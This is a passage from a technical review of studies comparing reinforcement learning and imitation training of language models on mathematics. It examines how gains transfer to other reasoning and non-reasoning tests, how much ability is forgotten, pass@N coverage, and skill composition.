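For the RL model, the relative gain on AIME 2024 is (55.7 − 13.0) / 13.0, or 3.28. The gains on the other three mathematics tests are 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the mean is 1.76. Nearly all of that mean comes from two 30-problem tests on which the base model scored low.

The relative gains on the other reasoning tests are 0.35 for GPQA, 0.37 for LiveCodeBench, 5.11 for ACPBench and 0.07 for HeadQA. Their mean is 1.48, and 100 × 1.48 / 1.76 is about 84. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the total gain. The table below repeats the calculation for all three models, then again without the test with the lowest starting score in each group.

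| Model and group | Index in the paper | Index from the scores | Without the lowest-scoring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, other reasoning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 (no ACPBench) |
| Imitation, thinking, other reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 (no ACPBench) |
| Imitation, non-thinking, other reasoning | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 (no ACPBench) |
| RL, non-reasoning | 29.3 | 29.3 | 4.6 (no CoQA) |
| Imitation, thinking, non-reasoning | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 (no CoQA) |
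| Imitation, non-thinking, non-reasoning | −250.2 | −250.3 | −246.7 (no CoQA) |

Four of the six values agree with the paper, to within rounding. The 68.6 may be a copying error, since it is also that model's ACPBench score. The paper also reports a mean of 60.0 for the RL model on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51.0. With the corrected values, imitation in thinking mode transfers as well as RL on this index, and imitation in non-thinking mode seems to transfer almost nine times as well. That last figure is an artifact of dividing by the model's mean relative gain in mathematics, which was only 0.18.

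The ACPBench gain is doubtful evidence of better reasoning. The base model scored 10.7%, which is lower than guessing would give on any multiple-choice test with nine options or fewer, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. The three trained models all scored between 65% and 69%, however much mathematics they had learned. The non-thinking imitation model gained only three points on AIME 2024 but had the highest ACPBench score of the three. Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the model, also in non-thinking mode, scored 64.3%. Almost any further training seems to have been enough to fix the format of the answers.

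On the three remaining tests, the RL model gained 9.5 points on average, mostly in science and programming. The thinking imitation model gained 0.9 points, because losses in programming and health questions almost cancelled its 13-point gain in science. The non-thinking imitation model lost 0.9 points. So RL on mathematics did transfer to other reasoning in this experiment, though the gain was modest and each method was trained only once.

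### What imitation lost

The evidence for a loss on the non-reasoning tests is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the index or on any single test. The thinking imitation model's scores fell by 27 points on IFEval, 29 on MC-TACO and 33 on HaluEval, while the RL model's scores stayed level or rose a little.

It is less clear that the model lost the abilities themselves. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual from invented content, and random guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program could not find a usable answer. Results from Qwen's instruction-trained version, which can run in either mode with the same weights, support this. It scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval in non-thinking mode, but 42.9% and 5.5% in thinking mode, almost the same as the thinking imitation model's scores. Much of the apparent forgetting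 could therefore come from imitating the teacher's long deliberation, which lowers scores on these tests.

One of Huan and colleagues' examples shows the habit. The models had to repeat a request word for word, with nothing before it, and then write the resignation email to a boss that it asked for. The RL model did both. The thinking imitation model broke the rule by starting with "Okay, so I need to", then went back and forth over what the user wanted, repeated itself for about 3,000 tokens and never produced the email.

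The habit of deliberating at length doesn't explain all of the losses. The MC-TACO score fell to 38.2% in the imitation model but stayed at 66.1% in Qwen's own thinking mode. The non-thinking imitation model, whose teacher did not deliberate at length, also lost 28 points on IFEval and 32 on HaluEval. Perhaps a model that sees only mathematics solutions for 140 steps starts to treat every request as a mathematics problem. Whatever the cause, users would get worse answers from the imitation models, even if the underlying knowledge survives.

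### Drift as an explanation

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to imitation moving the model further from its original state than RL does. They measured this drift both inside the network and in its output.

Each layer of the network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The study computed the hidden states' average position along two principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. It then measured how far this position, averaged over the layers, had moved after training. On the mathematics tests, the distance was 8.5 for RL, 19.2 for thinking imitation and 21.4 for non-thinking imitation.

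In the output, they compared the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to each next token. The KL divergence of two such distributions p and q is

Σ p · log(p / q),

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero if the models agree and grows as they differ. For non-thinking imitation it was 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval, against 0.084 and 0.019 for RL. They also had each trained model write an answer and looked up where every token stood in the base model's ranking of candidates. The average token had slipped by about one place for RL and by 10.6 places for non-thinking imitation. In the resignation email, 14 tokens of the RL model's answer had changed rank, mostly ones that the task called for. In the imitation model's answer there were 158, among them many instances of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

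These measurements are consistent with the idea that RL changes a model less, but they do not show that drift causes the forgetting. The distance the hidden states move evidently doesn't determine by itself whether a change does harm. On the non-reasoning tests, they moved almost equally far under RL (36.9) and thinking imitation (38.2), but the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% under RL and fell to 21.1% under thinking imitation. Non-thinking imitation moved them three times as far (113.7) but lowered the score less than thinking imitation did. Qwen's instruction-trained version moved furthest of all (129.8) and scored far above the base model.

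The comparison also changed the learning rate, which was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for imitation and 50 times smaller, 10⁻⁶, for RL. Some of the drift may come from imitation's larger steps. Ni and colleagues found that a much smaller learning rate prevented most of the damage imitation did to their model's tree search. An experiment that varied only the learning rate would help to separate its effect from that of the source of the training text.

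The length of training matters too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance in other domains fell early in imitation training, then recovered and improved as training continued. If this is common, some published failures come from stopping too early, and Huan and colleagues' experiment, which made 1.5 passes over the data, may have stopped before performance recovered. Ren, Wang and colleagues also found that training on poor solutions generally harmed performance in other domains, while training on long, verified ones helped. The improvement in reasoning came with a loss of safety, which none of the twelve tests above would have detected.

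### Later comparisons of imitation and RL

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, split reasoning into five skills to see which ones RL and imitation change. The skills are calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (following a process step by step), recalling facts, and diagnosis (finding an error planted in a solution). The RL models stayed fairly even across the skills. The imitation models often had one or two strong skills, typically diagnosis or calculation, but fell below the base model in others, such as simulation and enumeration.

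Some of the strength in diagnosis may again be a matter of style, because the test requires an explicit self-check as well as a correct answer, and models trained to imitate long solutions learn to write "let me check" throughout. Both methods transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks, less than the gains in the earlier study suggested. The two studies are not independent, since Huan is an author of both and the later one follows the earlier one's choice of models. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with Qwen and Gemma models provide a more independent comparison.

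A sharper case of forgetting comes from teaching a model to refute false theorems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) starts with 6,748 theorems from undergraduate mathematics and drops one condition from each. For instance, every group of prime order is cyclic, but the claim is false without "of prime order". A stronger model wrote a short program for each altered claim to check proposed counterexamples. After filtering, 4,707 false claims remained. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate 1,000 counterexamples, then trained with GRPO on the other claims, except for 201 kept for testing.

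On the test claims, the share of successful refutations rose from 30% to 35% after imitation, a change within the margin of error, and to 50% after RL. The more informative test used 347 true theorems, which the model should have recognised as true.

| Share of true theorems recognised | Same prompt style as in training | Plain true-or-false question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27% | 36% |
| After imitation | 0% | 21% |
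| Then RL with partial credit | 34% | 73% |
| Then RL with no partial credit | 65% | 84% |

After imitation, the model invented a counterexample to every true theorem when the prompt looked like those in training. The imitation data contained only false claims, so a counterexample had always been the right response. Asking the plain question, without the familiar cue, restored only part of the ability. The collapse occurred in all four training runs, which used different random seeds, and in a Gemma model.

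RL repaired the damage even though all the claims it trained on were also false, but how well it worked depended on the reward. One reward gave partial credit for an object that met the claim's conditions without refuting it, and Zouak and colleagues attribute the weaker repair to this. The two rewards led to about the same success at finding counterexamples, so a study that tested only the trained task would have missed the difference. The experiment added RL to imitation and did not test RL alone. It shows that imitating one-sided data can destroy a closely related skill, and that RL with a suitable reward can restore it.

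### Training on the student's own attempts

RL combines a reward with on-policy training, which means training on text the model has just written. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds experiments that test the two separately. It concludes that on-policy training is the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from a reward or from supervised learning. If this is right, a student model could learn a scaffold's ability without much forgetting, as long as the student writes the text and the scaffolded teacher only corrects it.

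This is roughly how on-policy distillation works. The student writes an answer, and the teacher states how probable it would have found each token. Each token then receives the score

−log(student's probability / teacher's probability).

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The student therefore gets guidance at the points it reaches, including those after its own mistakes.

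However, on-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao team used GRPO, an on-policy method, to train a model only on tasks that require searching the web. Its results on search tasks improved steadily, but its scores fell on most general tests, especially in mathematics, science and logic. Two of the RL models in Huan and colleagues' audit, both trained on mathematics, also fell by 8 and 10 points on GPQA's science questions.

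The Yuanbao team then added on-policy distillation. They trained four expert teachers, in mathematics, programming, logic and science, and continued the search training while the student also answered questions in those fields under the experts' guidance. They report that the final model kept its search ability and did better on general tests than the model they had started from. The method is useful for building one model that does everything, but the result is weak evidence on forgetting, because the student recovered through new training in the subjects it had been losing. A fairer test would apply on-policy distillation and ordinary imitation to the search tasks alone, with the same teacher and learning rate, and then compare how much ability the student loses in other subjects.

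### False signs of transfer

Scores on an untrained test can rise for reasons that have little to do with transfer. Probably the most common is that the base model presented its answers badly. Before training, only 45% of Qwen3-4B's counterexamples had the required form, and only 42% were expressions that the checking program could run. Imitation raised these figures to 100% and 82%, but successful refutations hardly increased. On a test that the base model had failed mostly because of the form of its answers, the same improvement in form could have looked like a large gain in ability.

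To distinguish gains in skill from gains in answer format, a study can report the share of readable answers separately from the share of correct ones, and give the base model a few worked examples in its prompt. A better check is a control model that learns only the answer format, like the one Molfetta and colleagues trained on a rule-following program's moves in their board-game study. The rule for reading answers also affects scores. Zouak and colleagues count an answer only if the model commits to it, because a more lenient rule substantially raised the untrained models' scores. A strict rule lowers those scores, which can make later gains look larger.

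A very low starting score exaggerates relative gains even when the answers are readable. In the audit, RL on mathematics took Llama-3.1-8B from 0.3% to 15.4% on ACPBench, a relative gain of about 5,000%. With those scores, the model's index for other reasoning is above 1,800, although the paper lists 88.5. Researchers can easily address this by reporting the scores before and after training, giving the gain in points next to any ratio, and recalculating the average with each test left out in turn. If the result depends on one test, the claim should be about that test.

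Test problems may also have appeared in the base model's pretraining data. Comparing scores before and after training may not remove this effect, because a base model can have memorized an answer but fail to produce it, and training that makes it write longer, more orderly solutions may help it do so. The score then rises without any new skill. Leaked problems in the non-mathematics tests would inflate the Transferability Index, while leaked mathematics problems would lower it by inflating the gain in the denominator.

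Testing on problems published after the base model's training data ends avoids leakage. Where that isn't possible, one can change the numbers or wording of old problems and check whether the gain remains. No model in the audit did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, and many did much worse. DAPO-Qwen-32B, for example, scored 57.0% on the 2024 exam and 34.7% on the 2025 exam. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the 2025 exam may simply have been harder.

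Lastly, a change in the prompt or the scaffold can be mistaken for a change in the weights. In the true-theorem test, rewording the question took one model from 34% to 73%. Testing the base model with one wording and the trained model with another could therefore create a false appearance of transfer or forgetting. Both models need the same prompts (preferably more than one), answer-length limit and scoring program.

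For agents, the clean design tests both the old and the new weights, each with and without the scaffold. The study of web agents by He and colleagues did not test the new weights without its scaffold, a function library, so it did not measure how much of the skill had moved into the weights.

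## New skills and methods the model already had

A model's score can rise after training because it uses an existing method more often or because it gains a method it lacked. Researchers call the first change reweighting, amplification or sharpening, and the second acquisition. Suppose a model tries local search on one packing problem in fifty and otherwise guesses a layout. If training makes it choose local search half the time, its score rises sharply, although it could already write such a search. Another model might never write a working local search before training, however often someone asks, and learn to do so during training.

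Reweighting methods the model already had helps in another domain only if the same methods work there, and it takes probability away from other methods that a third domain may need. Sampling the original model many times would have found similar solutions, though with more compute. A new skill could let the model solve problems in other domains that the original would miss in any realistic number of attempts. Alternating search and retraining could then keep raising the limit of what the model can do, whereas reweighting alone would only bring it closer to a fixed limit.

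### Success within many attempts

The usual way to look for this limit is to sample many answers. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N independent attempts. If it solves a given problem with probability R in one attempt, it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − R)ᴺ, so

pass@N = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ.

A problem with R = 1% adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and will almost certainly solve it within 1,024. Pass@1 therefore depends mostly on how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@1024 on how many problems it has any real chance of solving, which researchers call its coverage.

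Pass@1 and pass@1024 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of four problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@1024 is practically 100%. If training then raises its success rate to 50% on three of the problems and lowers it to zero on the fourth, pass@1 rises to 37.5% and pass@1024 falls to 75%.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns when they sampled 1,024 answers per question from Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The table shows pass@N in per cent.

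| Test | Model | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 15.7 | 51.4 | 75.9 | 90.0 |
| | After RL | 33.5 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 12.0 | 33.2 | 62.3 | 76.7 |
| | After RL | 24.0 | 51.2 | 74.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | Base | 36.7 | 91.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| | After RL | 46.0 | 84.5 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | Base | 3.8 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| | After RL | 9.9 | 28.7 | 40.5 | 51.0 |

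On AIME 2024, training more than doubled pass@1, but pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. Each AIME paper has only 30 questions, and the whole fall comes from two combinatorics problems. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved one of them three times and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. On the 2025 paper, the trained model gained two questions, one of which it solved only once. Cheng and colleagues' significance test gives p = 0.5 for both changes in pass@1024, so neither is evidence of a real shift.

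The figures for GPQA, a science test, need even more care. Each question has four options, so random guessing would answer 99% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. The base model's perfect score at 1,024 attempts is therefore no evidence of knowledge. The trained model's lower figure means that on a few questions it never picks the right option.

There was a clearer loss on CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, when the training also included 5,000 programming problems. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 238 to 228, with 12 gained and 22 lost. One lost problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. Every program the trained model wrote for it was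 too slow. The model had lost a method it used often, even though its average performance on the same kind of problem had improved.

### The claim that RL adds no new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this trade-off is general. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. They concluded that RL makes a model find correct answers more often but does not let it solve problems out of the base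 model's reach.

A model can reach a correct number by luck or faulty reasoning, especially over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions by hand. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 questions it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The RL model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were five of six and four of six, too few to compare the models but enough to show that the base model's rare successes were mostly real. Luck plays hardly any part in programming, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

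Yue and colleagues contrast RL with distillation from a stronger teacher, which often enabled the student to solve problems that its base model could not. Distilling a scaffold around the same model falls between the two. A scaffold that only samples and filters returns only solutions the model could have written without it. A tree search can also find solutions the model is very unlikely to write in a single attempt. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right move at each of ten steps, it writes a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts, while a search with a reliable checker at every step finds one after about a hundred proposals. Training on that solution teaches the model a new sequence of moves that it already chose fairly often.

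### Longer training and other replies

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that RL widens coverage if it runs for long enough. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) for this result and note that large gains generally appear on tests where the base model's coverage was low. This makes sense, because a base model that solves 98% of a test within 1,024 attempts can hardly improve on it. But Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink as training continued, so more steps on the same problems are probably not enough. They do name continued scaling as one of the changes that might let RL produce new abilities.

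The model's starting point for RL may also matter. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes experiments in which Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. This raised success with both one attempt and many, while imitation followed by RL mostly sharpened what the model could already do. However, Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrower coverage.

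Results from only a few attempts per problem cannot settle the dispute. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 rose from 3.1% to 8.0% and pass@16 from 21.9% to 31.7%. The trained model's lead grew from 4.9 percentage points at one attempt to 9.8 at 16, but the base model might still overtake it with more attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the base model needed more than 256 attempts to overtake the trained model on AIME 2024.

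Sampling also cannot prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain the right solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Qu therefore asks whether a model is likely to produce a correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, a property Qu calls effective support. By that definition, a rise from one success in a million attempts to one in two changes what the model can do, even if the old weights could already produce the solution.

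### The same mathematics in two models

RL increased the number of puzzles the models could solve on BoxNet, a planning task in which boxes have to reach their targets through a series of moves. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 100 BoxNet puzzles. Qwen's pass@1024, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's rose from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it lost 2,819 correct answers on puzzles it could already solve and gained only 1,011 on 14 new ones.

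In one of these new puzzles, the blue box has to move to an adjacent square before three boxes can all reach their targets. Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 after training only on mathematics. The initial failures put its true chance of success before training below 0.29% with 95% confidence, so it effectively could not solve the puzzle then, and training multiplied its success rate by about 250 or more.

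After the same mathematics training, the two models' scores on other kinds of task often moved in opposite directions. The changes, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Scientific knowledge (Science) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
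| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Calling a tool correctly (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildJailbreak) | 29.4 → 21.0 | 27.3 → 25.6 |

Gemma's and Qwen's scores changed in different directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though some of these changes were under a point. Both models improved in mathematics, so improvement there did not predict the results on other tests. The models may have differed partly because Gemma had already had instruction training and Qwen had not. An instruction-trained model has less to gain from learning to present an answer properly.

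Qwen's results are also less favourable to RL than those of Huan and colleagues, who trained the same base model on nearly the same problems. In their study, RL left instruction following about the same and improved the detection of invented content, but here both fell by almost seven points. Their large gain on ACPBench started from 10.7%, whereas the untrained model scored 54.3% here. This supports the suspicion that their 10.7% mostly reflected badly presented answers.

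Two examples from Qwen show how a model can get worse after training. When asked for facts about axolotls, the trained model made the correct tool call, as the base model had, but it no longer stopped there. It invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, so it failed the test. In the other example, the model had to judge whether an answer about two magazines was false. It accepted the false answer, which the base model had rejected, even though it was given the older magazine's founding date.

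Transfer was also harder to predict than progress in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less accurate for programming and planning.

### Fewer solution routes, and some unfamiliar ones

Cheng and colleagues then compared how Qwen solved problems before and after the mathematics training. They collected 16 answers from each version of the model to each of 240 questions from six tests of mathematics, science and programming. A stronger language model described the strategy behind each answer and sorted the descriptions into routes. Two answers share a route if they represent the problem in the same way and use the same main idea, even if one contains a calculation error.

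The average number of routes per question fell by 0.58, from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). In one programming problem, half the base model's answers used binary search, which searches a sorted list by repeated halving, while six compared all pairs and two sorted the positions. All 16 answers from the trained model used binary search, as would be expected if training reweighted methods the model already had.

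Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One task was to find every place where one text pattern occurs close to another. The base model always compared the occurrences pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

This does not prove that the route was new to the model. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, that route will be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases, and if it takes the route 1% of the time, in 85% of cases. Sixteen answers without the route are compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. A useful control would be a second batch of 16 answers from the base model, since some of these would also follow routes missing from the first. If one route per question had appeared only once in the first batch, about 6% of further answers should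 follow a new route by chance alone. Cheng and colleagues give no such figure, so it is unclear how much of the 12.7% is due to chance. Binary search itself was not new, since the base model had used it on the other problem. At most, the trained model learned to use it on a question where the base model rarely or never had.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain how mathematics training can change a model's choices in other domains, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as two steps. The model picks a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. If it picks binary search with probability 0.3 and carries it out correctly 80% of the time, binary search contributes 0.24 to its success rate. RL makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this change spreads to a new problem to the extent that the network represents that problem similarly to the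 training problems.

Let gᵢ(z) be the factor by which training changed the probability of strategy z on training problem i, and cᵢ the overlap between that problem and the new one. For the new problem, each strategy's old probability p(z) turns into the weight

p(z) × g₁(z)^c₁ × g₂(z)^c₂ × …,

and dividing the weights by their sum gives the new probabilities. Suppose there is one training problem with an overlap of 0.5, on which strategy a rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and strategy b fell from 0.8 to 0.2. If the model was evenly split on the new problem, a gets the weight 0.5 × √4 = 1 and b gets 0.5 × √¼ = 0.25. The model now picks a 80% of the time.

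The theorem describes where long training ends up when the penalty for moving away from the original model is vanishingly small. Only the strategies with the most support from the training problems keep any probability, and the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. For example, suppose a base model picks strategies a, b and c with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and always carries them out correctly. If a and b worked equally well in training and c did not, the probabilities become 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for a, 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for b, and zero for c.

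| Strategies that solve the new problem | Success before training | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| b or c | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Only c | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training thus produces transfer, partial forgetting or complete forgetting, depending on what the new problem requires. It can also raise pass@1 while reducing coverage. On a test with nine problems that need strategy a and one that needs strategy c, pass@1 rises from 47% to about 56%, but the trained model can never solve more than 90% of the problems, while the base model soon solves all of them. Coverage can also rise sharply while pass@1 barely changes. Raising the probability of a rare strategy from 0.02% to 0.2% increases the chance of success within 1,024 attempts from 19% to 87%. Wider coverage on BoxNet could therefore come from a strategy the model already had.

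Imitation differs from RL because it strengthens only what the teacher demonstrated. If a and b both work on the training problems but the teacher always uses b, imitation in this model drives the probability of b to 1 and of the others to 0. Success on problems that need a then falls from 0.5 to 0, where RL would have raised it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the teacher's habits suit the student. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why imitating the same 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model hurt Gemma on all 14 tests outside mathematics but Qwen on only ten. Qwen scored higher on GPQA after imitation (56.1%) than after RL (47.3%). Several of Gemma's scores fell to zero or nearly so, which again suggests that it gave unreadable answers as well as losing strategies.

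The theorem's assumptions are strong. The list of strategies is fixed, and the base model gives every one of them some probability. Acquisition is therefore impossible by construction, and the theorem can show only that reweighting is enough to produce the observed patterns. The network's internal representations do not change during training. Those of the training problems have to be orthogonal, meaning that no problem overlaps with another. (The proof also works if they are merely linearly independent, but 48,000 problems would still need at least 48,000 dimensions.)

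The formula for success on a new problem also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy there, which leaves out the case where a model calculates more accurately after mathematics training and so does better in physics. And in the limit, a strategy with even the slightest advantage displaces the others. If b had failed on a single training problem that a solved, b would have vanished as well, whereas the real model still used 2.66 routes per question after 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure the overlaps in Qwen or Gemma. Their theory offers a reason for the opposite shifts in the two models but did not predict which tests would gain.

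### From puzzles to hard mathematics

A stronger test of transfer is to train a model in one domain and measure its coverage in another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an openly documented model with seven billion weights, on four kinds of grid-based logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. They then tested it on 100 very hard competition problems from OlymMATH. Its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose from 16% to 36%, and its success rate on a single attempt rose from 1.5% to 3.2%.

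The starting model could not solve any of the test puzzles, so RL would have had no successes to reinforce. The model therefore first learned to imitate correct solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek Reasoner. It then trained with GSPO, an RL method related to GRPO that was more stable on answers of up to 28,000 tokens.

| Model | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
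|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Then ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Or RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

Maniparambil and colleagues had a small classifier label each passage of the models' reasoning, for example as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On the hard problems, the starting model's answers had about three passages each. After imitation they had about 20, including checks and hypotheses, which had hardly occurred before. Ordinary RL lengthened the longest unbroken run of calculating, checking and setting up notation from 3.2 to 6.6 passages, but it made hypotheses 70% rarer and backtracking 80% rarer.

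The novelty bonus was meant to prevent this. Among the correct answers to a puzzle, it gives a slightly higher reward to those whose tokens were less likely under a frozen copy of the model from before RL. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypotheses returned to about 60% of theirs. On one problem, the ordinary RL model used an inequality to derive a minimum of 480, noted that the conditions for reaching it could not all hold, and gave 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus started from a wrong guess of 784, found that it failed a check, and worked out the correct minimum, about 482.

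The gain from 16% to 36% is too large to be chance, but how much of it comes from the bonus is uncertain. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that ordinary RL missed and missed nine that ordinary RL solved, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. It gave only 24 correct answers in 512 attempts at those 16 problems, so it solved most of them only once or twice. The 36% also comes from the training step with the best mathematics result, which biases the figure upward.

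Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the higher pass@32 as a higher ceiling on what the model can do. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show this. A model that fails 32 times may still have a 9% chance of success per attempt, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments RL models often led at 16 or even 256 attempts before falling behind. Pass@1 and pass@32 also both slightly more than doubled, as one would expect if rare successes had become twice as common. Sampling the starting model a few thousand times on the newly solved problems would be a better test.

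### Learning to combine what is already there

The puzzle training almost certainly did not teach the model mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues chose a model that already had mathematical knowledge from pretraining and instruction training, and they attribute the gain to better search and checking over that knowledge. Most of the improvement on AIME came from imitation, which changed the model from answering briefly to reasoning at length. Long solutions from an unrelated field might have had the same effect, but the study had no such control.

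The remaining possibility is that the model learned to combine its knowledge and methods in ways it had not managed before. Qu separates this from reweighting and acquisition. If a model can already produce whole solutions, RL can amplify them. If it has every component skill but rarely puts them together, its problem is composition. If it lacks some of the components, it has to acquire them, which may take further supervised training before RL can help. Testing the component skills separately and sampling whole solutions many times can distinguish these cases.

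The clearest example of composition is an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), as described by Qu. They taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine functions, and the ability carried over to new settings. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, RL did not help models that had mastered every component but never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations produced some initial successes, and RL then improved the models substantially. A scaffold could also produce those initial successes by finding the first complete solutions.

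Learning to combine skills also seems to require practice on combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three than models given ordinary RL. A model with four billion weights averaged 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train two mathematical skills separately. Each skill improved, in one case by nearly 70 points from 13%, but the models did poorly on problems that required both.

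Some ways of combining skills are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training, which suggests that they reused the smaller calculations. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult throughout.

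There is thus good evidence that RL can teach new combinations of existing skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether RL can teach wholly new skills. The experiments on chained problems and Countdown stay within a single domain, so they do not show that a model that has learned to chain two mathematics problems can also chain, say, a literature search and a statistical analysis.

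## Which domains help which

Countdown trees and chained equations are both mathematical tasks. To test how well gains from RL transfer to other domains, researchers train several copies of one model, each on a single domain, and then test every copy on all of the domains. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025. Their results agree for some pairs of domains and conflict for others. The conflicts often arise because the untrained model could not present an answer properly.

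### Four domains and one model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most complete numbers in *When Domains Interact*. They trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. Each copy worked through 5,000 problems from one domain 15 times, with eight attempts per problem. The science problems are all multiple-choice. The logic problems are knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out which are which from their statements. The puzzles domain mixes 36 types of computer-generated brain-teaser. The table gives the rise in accuracy from the first training step to the last, in percentage points.

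| Trained on | Mathematics test (MATH500) | Science test (GPQA) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
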